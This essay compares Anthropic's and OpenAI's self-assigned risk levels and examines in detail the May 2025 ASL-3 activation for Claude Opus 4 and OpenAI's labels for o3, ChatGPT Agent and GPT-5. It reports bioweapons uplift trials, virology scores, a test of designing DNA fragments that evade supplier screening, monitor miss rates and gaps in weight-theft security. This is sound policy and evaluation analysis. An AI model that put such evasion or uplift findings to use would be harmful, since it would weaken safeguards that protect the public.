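# AI Risk Designations: Company Policy or Measured Capability?

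## What a declared risk level says about a model

AI risk designations are levels that AI companies assign to their own models, under safety policies they write themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses AI Safety Levels, of which ASL-2 and ASL-3 matter most here. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has two levels, High and Critical. A model's designation determines how much protection the company has to put around it, such as filters against dangerous requests and defences against theft. Senior people at the company make the final decision.

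Some declared risk levels come close to measuring how dangerous a model is, but companies have also declared levels because their tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a team of more than 30 people, multiple companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

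### How the two policies work

Both companies name an ability that would make a catastrophe more likely, test whether a model has it, and attach safeguards to the answer.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, calls such an ability a capability threshold. Most of the argument about labels concerns the lower of its two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic compares this help with what those people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. The higher CBRN threshold covers help to state weapons programmes, and two other thresholds cover the automation of AI research.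 Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks in this version and promised only to keep assessing the risk.

ASL-2 is the baseline, with refusal training and defences against opportunistic attackers. A model that reaches the lower CBRN threshold needs the ASL-3 safeguards, which have to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. They also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from most thieves short of state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without any filters. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what Anthropic built: separate AI models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons, a bounty for people who find ways around them, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

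Anthropic's policy requires a full round of testing when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. Anthropic defines that as a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms, or as six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. Testers map out how an attacker could do harm, then try hard to get the model to show the relevant abilities. They also test versions without safety training or refusals, called helpful-only models, because an attacker might steal the weights or trick the model out of refusing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide based on a report of the findings. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but version 2.2 was in force when the company first declared ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

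The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's shorter explanation for the public, defines High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as one that could open up unprecedented pathways. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

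For biology, a model has High capability if it can meaningfully help a novice (someone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development. In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards. An earlier version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI removed because they had played no part in how it ran the process. The two remaining labels therefore serve more as thresholds for requiring safeguards than as a scale.

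The two companies' thresholds for help to novices sound nearly identical, and the protections attached to them are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes both ASL-3 and High as tighter security combined with measures against misuse. But OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic compares it with those available in 2023. A model could therefore, in principle, reach one threshold and not the other even if both companies agreed about what it can do.

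OpenAI's testing starts with automated evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. For more evidence, it can order "deep dives", such as probing by human experts or wet-lab studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not detail the capability evaluations. An outsider therefore cannot work out the label from the framework and a set of scores.

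### One label, three possible statements

A company may put a model under its stricter risk level because the model has the dangerous ability, because the company could not rule it out, or because the company chose to apply the safeguards whatever the tests would show.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and run more tests, and in *Path to Astra* it stated that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold. The August statement is mostly about the state of OpenAI's evidence, although a weak model would not produce evidence of that kind. The September statement is a finding about the model itself.

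After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, which stayed at ASL-2, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, even if nobody had yet determined that the model needed them. The company wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and to start finding their faults early. When that next model arrived, the tests also could not rule out the dangerous ability, so its label reflected both the earlier decision and the test results.

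A designation is precautionary if the company declares it without having established that the model crossed the threshold. The vocabulary makes such designations easy to misread. Strictly, ASL-3 is the name of a set of safeguards, though "ASL" also referred to models until Anthropic changed the definition in October 2024. Under the current glossary, the ASL-3 Standard applies when a model "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate", which does not require a finding that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic still uses the term in the older sense in its ASL-3 activation report, which contains the phrase "ASL-3 models".

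OpenAI's terms have the opposite problem, because "High capability" names an ability even when the company has not confirmed that the model has it. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI decided to "treat" the product launch as High capability in biology while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. The word "treat" marks the designation as a company decision rather than a measured result, and that distinction is lost when someone copies only the label into a table.

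### Rule-out tests, rule-in tests and the burden of proof

A company can test a model at length and still not know whether it has crossed a risk threshold, largely because of the limits on what the tests can show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which was released with the models and reports their test results, divides evaluations into two kinds. One kind, the rule-out test, is meant to show that a model falls below a threshold. If the model does badly, the company can be confident that it lacks the ability, but a good result leaves the question open. For example, someone who fails a written virology exam will not be much use as a laboratory coach, but many people who pass would not be much use either.

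A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It sets a higher bar than a rule-out test and usually involves a human trial of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Such trials are slow and hard to run, and most of Anthropic's evaluations are rule-out tests. Even a trial done on paper is a weak stand-in for a real attack, since an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the world.

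As models improve, they start passing the rule-out tests well before anyone can show that they are dangerous. The scoring of one evaluation in the system card reflects this gap. The evaluation consists of long virology tasks in which a model must work through the steps of acquiring a pathogen, including the laboratory protocols. A score below 50% rules out the ASL-3 ability, a score above 80% rules it in, and anything between calls for further evaluation. Similarly, in Anthropic's uplift trial, an uplift of 2.8 times or less keeps the risk acceptable and 5 times or more would add significant risk, but anything between falls into neither category.

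Suppose a model scores 65% on the virology tasks and further evaluation doesn't make its risk any clearer. Its label depends on the burden of proof, which is the rule for what the company has to show and what it assumes when the evidence is inconclusive.

| Score | Company must show that the ability is absent | Company must show that the ability is present |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | No label | No label |
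| 65% | Label | No label |
| 85% | Label | Label |

The two columns give the same labels to weak models and to very strong ones, but opposite labels to the model in the middle, even though the test results are the same. Real decisions draw on many tests, which makes this middle range harder to see but does not eliminate it. More testing can narrow the range but takes time, and Anthropic notes that determining models' status takes longer as they approach the thresholds of concern.

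Anthropic's 2025 policy requires the company to show through tests that a model's capabilities "fall sufficiently far below the Capability Thresholds" to keep it at ASL-2. If the company cannot show this, it commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The policy has no separate category for models whose status is unknown, and groups them with models that have crossed the threshold.

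Anthropic gives no number for how far below a threshold a model must be to count as sufficiently far from it. It once used a sixfold buffer but dropped it in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set the size precisely. Part of the margin covers the months after testing, when someone might fine-tune the model, or steal it and improve it. Yet a footnote also describes a model "just barely below the threshold" that stays at ASL-2 while the company limits further training, which is slightly at odds with the main text. Much depends on the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In another footnote, Anthropic anticipated that there might be "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company adopts the safeguards anyway because it cannot rule out the risk.

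OpenAI's framework has no equivalent default. The decision draws on the test results and on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group can find that a model crossed the threshold, find that it did not, or ask for deeper study, and OpenAI does not specify what follows if the deeper study is also inconclusive. The framework does lean towards caution elsewhere. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. Still, two careful committees could apply this framework to the same 65% result and reach different decisions.

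### When declaring pays

Decision theory can illustrate why companies might place the burden differently, though neither policy contains such a formula. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, given all the tests so far. Let U be the loss from applying safeguards that turn out to be unneeded. Let M be the loss from leaving a model with that ability without safeguards, minus the loss the safeguards would have caused.

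If the company declares the level, it wastes U in the case where the model lacks the ability, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × U. If it does not declare, it suffers M in the case where the model has the ability, for an expected cost of p × M. Declaring is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × U, which rearranges to:

p > U / (U + M)

Suppose two firms read the same evidence in the same way and both set p at 0.3, so both think the model probably lacks the ability. One firm thinks that leaving a capable model unguarded would be nine times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, so M = 9U. Its cut-off is U/(10U), or 0.1, and it declares. The other firm thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so M = U. Its cut-off is 0.5, and it does not declare. Requiring a firm to show that the ability is absent works like a low cut-off. With M = 9U, the firm has to be at least 90% sure that the ability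 is missing before it can leave the label off.

An outsider therefore cannot determine p from the label. If the first firm declares the risk level, the outsider learns only that p is above 0.1, which can be true even when the model is very probably harmless.

M and U also depend on things outside the model. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to weaken their required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection. OpenAI's conditions for doing so include keeping its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic reasons that it would then add little to the world's risk. In the formula, M falls and the cut-off rises even though the model has not changed.

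As for U, Anthropic's announcement of the ASL-3 safeguards mentions "only moderate compute overhead" and some blocking of legitimate questions, which presumably affects mostly biologists. The overhead can be larger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put it at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. A company can limit U by making the label provisional, as Anthropic did when it kept open the option of removing the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

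The largest saving probably comes from reusing safeguards built for earlier models. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new ones for this reason. If the firm with M = U, both equal to 1, already runs filters and monitoring for an older model, safeguarding a new one might cost a fifth of what it did before. U would then fall to 0.2, and M would rise to 1.8, because M is the harm minus what the safeguards would have cost. The cut-off would drop from 0.5 to 0.2/(0.2 + 1.8), or 0.1. With p still at 0.3, the firm would now declare, although it had learned nothing new about the model.

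Anthropic was in this position by 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic justified this by its assessment of the risk and did not mention effort or expense. But because the protections were already in place, being cautious about the next model took much less of both than it had in May 2025.

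## Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. Opus 4 was its first model under the ASL-3 safeguards, while Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could not clearly rule this out. It called ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action".

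Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME magazine that someone could try to synthesise "something like COVID" and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this might be possible. But he also said, as Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025), "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". The first remark alone would make ASL-3 sound like a test result.

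Anthropic had chosen ASL-3 for its next top model before it could know how that model would score. In its announcement, Anthropic noted that its policy lets it apply a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs it. The tests therefore did not have to show that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Anthropic focused instead on whether Opus 4 needed a stronger standard and whether Sonnet 4 could do without ASL-3.

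Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote a report, which a second internal team criticised. The testers collected scores for the executives who made the decision, covering every model version tested during training, including versions without safety training. The published scores come mostly from the final models, and Anthropic keeps some results and thresholds secret, so the executives probably saw somewhat more alarming results than the public did.

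All the detailed public evidence for the ASL-3 designation concerns biology. Anthropic ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests of its own. It relied on the British and American government AI institutes for chemical testing and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for radiological and nuclear testing. It does not publish the nuclear results.

### The bioweapons planning trial

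In its most direct test of the threshold, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 participants up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Dividing each score by the control score gives an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4 (Anthropic evidently used unrounded scores). Under the same grading, the older Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 times.

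All the participants made critical failures in their plans, but Anthropic's September 2025 essay *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* reports that the groups with Claude made substantially fewer. A plan with even one fatal mistake does not produce a weapon. But the participants had two days, while Anthropic's threshold allows an attacker up to a year, in which someone might find and fix the mistake.

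Opus 4's result was 2.53 times, within the acceptable range below Anthropic's lower threshold of 2.8 times. Anthropic still considered the result too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3.

That caution was reasonable given how few people took part. Uplift is a ratio, so a small change in a low control score changes it a lot. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of 2.86, above the 2.8 threshold. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 percentage points for both groups, so a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. For Sonnet 4 to reach 2.8, the control group would have had to average 15%.

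With a control score of 25%, the upper line of 5 times requires a score of 125%. Anthropic also gives an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which requires 105% if it means the difference between the two scores. If 100% is the top mark, no group could have reached either line, and even participants who wrote perfect plans would have shown an uplift of only 4 times. The trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model had crossed the threshold.

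Soon after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out the 125% problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. They allow that the line could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic does not state the range of scores in the system card. They also suggest that Anthropic may calculate raw uplift another way, by dividing the difference between the scores by the score of the group with the model. An uplift of 5 times would then always equal a raw uplift of 0.8, since 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. This might explain why Anthropic paired the two numbers, but the required score would still be 125%.

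Under either definition, a group can reach the upper lines only if the control group scores 20% or less. Perhaps Anthropic expected a weaker control group, but it does not explain where the numbers came from.

### The virology tasks and written tests

The other tests gave mixed results, and several of them had lines that are hard to interpret.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
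| Planning trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more significant | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.720 | 0.635 |
| Bioweapons knowledge | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
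| Laboratory questions | Human level on all four sets | Three of four | Near human level |

The two long virology tasks produced the most worrying scores. In the best of five attempts at each, Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above the rule-in line, and 0.720 on the second, in the middle range. Anthropic wrote that these results increased its concern, but it did not explain why a score above its own rule-in line was not conclusive for the first task.

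There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.83. Most of the improvement over earlier models came from designing genetic sequences, which is done at a computer rather than a laboratory bench. Counting the best of five attempts also overstates the model's usefulness to an attacker, who may not be able to tell which attempt is right. Anthropic makes this second argument itself about a creative biology test, where it prefers Opus 4's average score of 0.45 to the 0.81 the model reached when counting the best of 30 attempts.

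The results on the 33 questions about biological weapons pointed the other way. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each outperformed experts on 17 of them, well short of 27 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considers the test unreliable because it depends on human graders.

The line of 27 is also very high. The experts had doctorates in relevant fields, and an equally skilled expert would presumably beat them on about half of the questions. A score of 17 out of 33 may therefore mean that the model already knew about as much as an expert, although the capability threshold only requires that it significantly help people with basic training. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, calls the lines for this test and for the planning trial absurd.

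The virology questions with images come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed to measure how well someone can solve practical laboratory problems. Anthropic calls the test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the expert average. Ho and Berg think this is probably a mistake, since the best score by any model at the time was only 43.8%. The disagreement is partly about what "saturated" means. Once models beat the experts, a company can no longer use the test to rule out the dangerous ability, but it can still use the test to compare models because scores have plenty of room to rise.

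Opus 4 reached human level on three of the four sets of laboratory questions taken from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark, but fell well short on the fourth, which covers reading figures. Anthropic's threshold required human level on all four. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic had called this test saturated for Sonnet 3.7, and no longer valid for ruling anything out, but that Anthropic did not mention this when it reused the test for the Claude 4 models.

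In another test, the models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Every model met one of these two requirements, but none met both.

Anthropic asked biosecurity specialists at Deloitte to spend three days trying to get dangerous help from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Sonnet 4 had also improved, but in their view not enough to increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

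Anthropic was much more definite that neither model needed ASL-4 than that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. ASL-4 is the next level up and concerns help to state weapons programmes. An outside expert spent two days testing Opus 4 on the design of new biological weapons and found it about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 that did not refuse requests. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the rule-out line. On the other two, many answers scored above it, but Anthropic found that models could do well on some of the tasks by recalling or looking up published results.

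### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks, both above the 0.50 threshold for ruling the ability out and below the threshold for ruling it in. Anthropic correctly commented that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", but the policy puts the burden on Anthropic to rule the ability out, so the relevant threshold is 0.50.

In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic went further and wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern. That seems too strong for a model that scored 0.635 on a test where 0.80 rules the ability in.

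Anthropic had other evidence for giving Sonnet 4 an ASL-2 label. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 was not far above the 1.53 of Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared for ASL-2. Deloitte's specialists also found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. If Anthropic was right about Sonnet 3.7, the similarity is a decent argument for giving Sonnet 4 the same label.

Anthropic also repeatedly compares Sonnet 4 with Opus 4, but this is a weaker argument. As Stein-Perlman objects, Sonnet 4 could be less capable than Opus 4 and still have the dangerous ability. Anthropic had not established whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold, so the fact that Sonnet 4 is less capable does not show that it is below the threshold.

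Another weakness of the planning trial was that the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its decision. The trial scores partly support this expectation, because to reach an uplift of 2.8 the group would have needed to average 70% instead of 42%, a higher average than the Opus 4 group's.

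But Opus 4 was also under 2.8, and Anthropic still could not rule out ASL-3 for it. In practice, Anthropic's cutoff was somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53, but the system card does not specify it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much better the final version of Sonnet 4 would have had to be to change the label.

Anthropic's earlier plan may be part of the explanation. It covered only the company's next most advanced model, which turned out to be Opus 4, so Anthropic had a prior plan for only one of the two models with unclear results.

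### Was Anthropic right to activate ASL-3?

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological testing of eight AI developers and concluded that it did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They consider a high score on a written test ambiguous because such tests leave out much of what makes the real work difficult. About 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations were automatically graded written tests of this kind.

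Many of the remaining tests were hard to assess for lack of detail. Ho and Berg accept that companies have to withhold some information that could help an attacker, but doubt that this explains all the gaps. Publishing the range of possible scores in the planning trial, for instance, would hardly help anyone build a weapon.

Ho and Berg also consider two objections from people who doubt that AI adds much to the risk. Making a virus takes manual skill, which people acquire only through practice, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. A trial in which people write plans provides little evidence about either. Ho and Berg give both objections some weight but note that expert virologists do not treat manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others. Those who worry more about the risk can also reply that quite a lot of people already have access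 to suitable laboratories.

Anthropic has a little evidence about manual skill. In 2024 it ran a pilot in a real laboratory with eight people. Some had a version of Claude and the others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift from Claude, but reported that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without it. This suggests that a lack of laboratory experience may stop fewer people than the doubters think. The pilot was small and its protocols were fairly basic, so it is weak evidence on both points. By September 2025 Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger study.

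Despite their criticisms, Ho and Berg judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests covered a decent part of developing a weapon and the models were doing well on them, which made the danger hard to rule out. This conclusion depends on where the burden of proof lies. Someone who thinks a company should demonstrate a danger before restricting a model could accept all their findings about the tests and still call the activation premature.

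Ho and Berg also found that Anthropic had disclosed more than its competitors. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk thresholds for any of their individual tests. Outsiders could spot an apparently impossible threshold in Anthropic's trial only because Anthropic had published it.

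The label is also little help in comparing Opus 4 with other companies' models. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but they could not tell how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

By September 2025, Anthropic had not used its option to return Opus 4 to ASL-2. It was still applying the new filters to the Opus 4 family only, and still described this as a precaution.

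### The late change to the security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to cover. The new version of the policy excluded theft of the model's weights by "sophisticated insiders" and by insiders working for a state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An employee with no particular skill at theft could therefore qualify.

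Anthropic argued that ASL-3 security did not need to cover these people. It reasoned that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of users getting hold of an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause that than a theft, and that relatively few employees would be able to steal the weights. On its updates page, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision".

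Critics doubted that the exclusion was minor. Anthropic does not say how many employees can request access, or which systems "process" weights, so the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminal hackers, whom ASL-3 is still meant to stop, often get in by taking over an employee's account, and a company that does not defend against its own employees may be less prepared for such attacks. A stolen model could also spread from the first thief to many others, creating the situation Anthropic considers most dangerous.

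Anthropic kept some protection against insiders. According to its report on the safeguards, employees who need access to the weights have to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. These controls make theft by a single employee harder, though the standard no longer requires Anthropic to stop every such theft.

Once Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, it needed the ASL-3 safeguards immediately or, failing that, interim measures such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. It is unclear why Anthropic relaxed the security standard just before the release if it already met the old one. If it did not, it should have been using interim measures. It may have been, but outsiders cannot tell from the documents Anthropic published.

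Because ASL-3 refers to a set of safeguards, Anthropic can change what the label means by editing the policy. With this change, ASL-3 required less on 14 May than on 13 May, although no model had become safer.

### The dropped promise about ASL-4

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), a newsletter article from the day of the release, concerns a promise in the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The idea was that a company should know what the next level of danger looks like before it reaches the current one.

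Anthropic dropped this commitment on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4. In the changelog at the end of the policy, it argued that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels and that the commitment would therefore add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards. In the summary on its updates page, Anthropic mentioned the new promise but not the removal of the old one.

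An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy defines capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also included tests to warn when a model was approaching ASL-4, and that the current policy did not contain them.

Anthropic partly made up for this in the system card by reporting several biological tests for ASL-4, so it did some of what it had originally promised, though only after withdrawing the promise. But it called its work on ASL-4 threats preliminary and said that one of the tests, on creative biology, had no clear threshold. It had also not yet described the ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to do in a future policy update.

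Read literally, the original promise might not have applied to Opus 4, because the model's ASL-3 label was precautionary. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its commitment if it was only treating the model as though it had reached ASL-3. But a company that acts as though its model has crossed a threshold would normally be expected to accept the obligations that come with crossing it, and in 2023 those included defining ASL-4.

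## ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 compared with o3, July and August 2025

In 2025, OpenAI released three systems with much the same ability in biology but treated only two as High. The reasoning model o3 came out on 16 April without the label. ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses websites, runs code and carries out multi-step tasks, received the label when it was released on 17 July, as did GPT-5 on 7 August. The same version of the Preparedness Framework applied to all three, so a change in the written rules cannot explain the change in label.

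### o3, "on the cusp" but below High

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* states that several tests put the company's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI expected models to cross this threshold "in the near future", but its Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 was still below High. The phrase "on the cusp" had already appeared in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025), which covers a research tool that ran on an early version of o3.

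OpenAI gave o3 four biology tests, with mixed results. On long written questions about creating a biological threat, the helpful-only version seemed able to pull together information on all five stages, from idea to release. On questions about tacit knowledge, which people pick up only by doing the work or knowing those who do, o3 beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile but not the experts' consensus score of 80%. It beat the human average of 40% on virology troubleshooting, as did the older GPT-4o, but it mostly scored below the median expert's 42% on correcting faulty laboratory protocols.

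OpenAI concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It considered this a limited risk because experts already know so much and the High threshold is about novices. OpenAI did not explain why help that works for an expert would fail a novice. There may be a good reason, such as the expert's ability to spot the model's mistakes.

Stein-Perlman objected in June, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, that o3's scores certainly did not seem to rule out dangerous ability, and that OpenAI had not said what results would change its mind. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found no concrete conditions of this kind in the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

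The virology test was also probably too easy to show how much o3 had improved. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues point out that o3 scored 44% in that format and o1 only 35%. SecureBio published this recommendation after o3's release, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. The nine-point gain from o1 to o3 is larger than any difference SecureBio later measured on virology between o3 and the two labelled systems.

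Although o3 did not have the label, OpenAI had already safeguarded it with a monitor, a separate AI model that can block answers about biological and chemical weapons. In a simulation on 309 conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe, the monitor missed four. OpenAI cautioned that the simulation did not cover attackers who change tactics after being blocked.

### The argument from small steps

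OpenAI began preparing the public for a High model in June. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described the safeguards OpenAI was adding as its models became more capable. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach the High level. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent a month later.

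OpenAI had no definitive evidence that Agent had crossed the threshold, so it based its argument on the cumulative effect of small gains. Agent was an incremental improvement on earlier models, which were "already on the cusp". OpenAI wrote that each recent increase in capability "may appear minor" when "considered in isolation", but it believed that such increases could together take a model past the threshold.

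This argument matters because comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large total gain. Suppose chance moves a test score by about three points either way, and each new model scores two points higher than the last. A company that makes only these comparisons will never find a clear difference, even though the score rises ten points over five releases. It can avoid this mistake by comparing each model with a fixed threshold, or with the last model it had independent grounds to clear. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 partly because it resembled Sonnet 3.7. That reasoning is fine once but would become dangerous if Anthropic repeated it for every release.

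The argument also justifies acting before anyone can locate the threshold exactly, but it does not show which model crossed it. Suppose that, on a made-up scale of ability, o3 is at 50, Agent is at 52, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 65. The probability that o3 has crossed it is then 5/20, or 25%, and the probability that Agent has crossed it is 7/20, or 35%. The probability that the threshold lies between the two models is only 10%. If Agent has crossed it, the probability that o3 had already crossed it is 25/35, or about 71%.

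On these numbers, a company that declares a level whenever the probability exceeds 30% would label Agent but not o3. The first model to exceed a cut-off may well be similar to the one before it, so OpenAI's two decisions can be consistent, but only for a narrow range of cut-offs. A company with a cut-off of 10% would have labelled both models, and one with a cut-off of 50% would have labelled neither.

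The same argument would have applied to o3 in April, because OpenAI already considered its models to be on the cusp and o3 was a further improvement. OpenAI did not explain why a series of small improvements justified the label in July but not three months earlier.

### What testers found in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's own tests showed little difference between Agent and o3. Agent with browsing had the highest score so far on correcting laboratory protocols, but it still scored below the median expert. It did no better than earlier models on virology.

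SecureBio looked for things that Agent could do and o3 could not. Eight of its staff used a helpful-only version of Agent through ChatGPT. They found it better than o3 on tasks that benefit from collecting and analysing many sources, and roughly at o3's level on tasks that benefit little from this. For the virology test, they picked 15 questions that o3 usually failed and 10 that it always answered correctly. Like o3, Agent failed the hard questions and answered the easy ones correctly.

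Agent scored below o3 on the next two tests, which covered human pathogens and molecular biology. The product apparently changed while SecureBio was using it. Agent stopped doing long chains of searches and began answering after a single short burst of reasoning, typically about 15 seconds. These results are therefore poor evidence of what Agent could do when it was working normally.

The clearest gain came on World-Class Biology, a test built from problems that only a few scientists could solve. SecureBio chose ten questions that o3 typically got wrong and that require a thorough literature search, for example to find a fact that appears in only one publication. Agent answered 4 of the 10 correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

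This result is suggestive, but ten questions is a small sample. If Agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, it would still have got four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 tended to fail, so a model of equal ability with different weaknesses would look better than o3 on them. However, these were also questions where better searching ought to help, so the result is in the expected direction.

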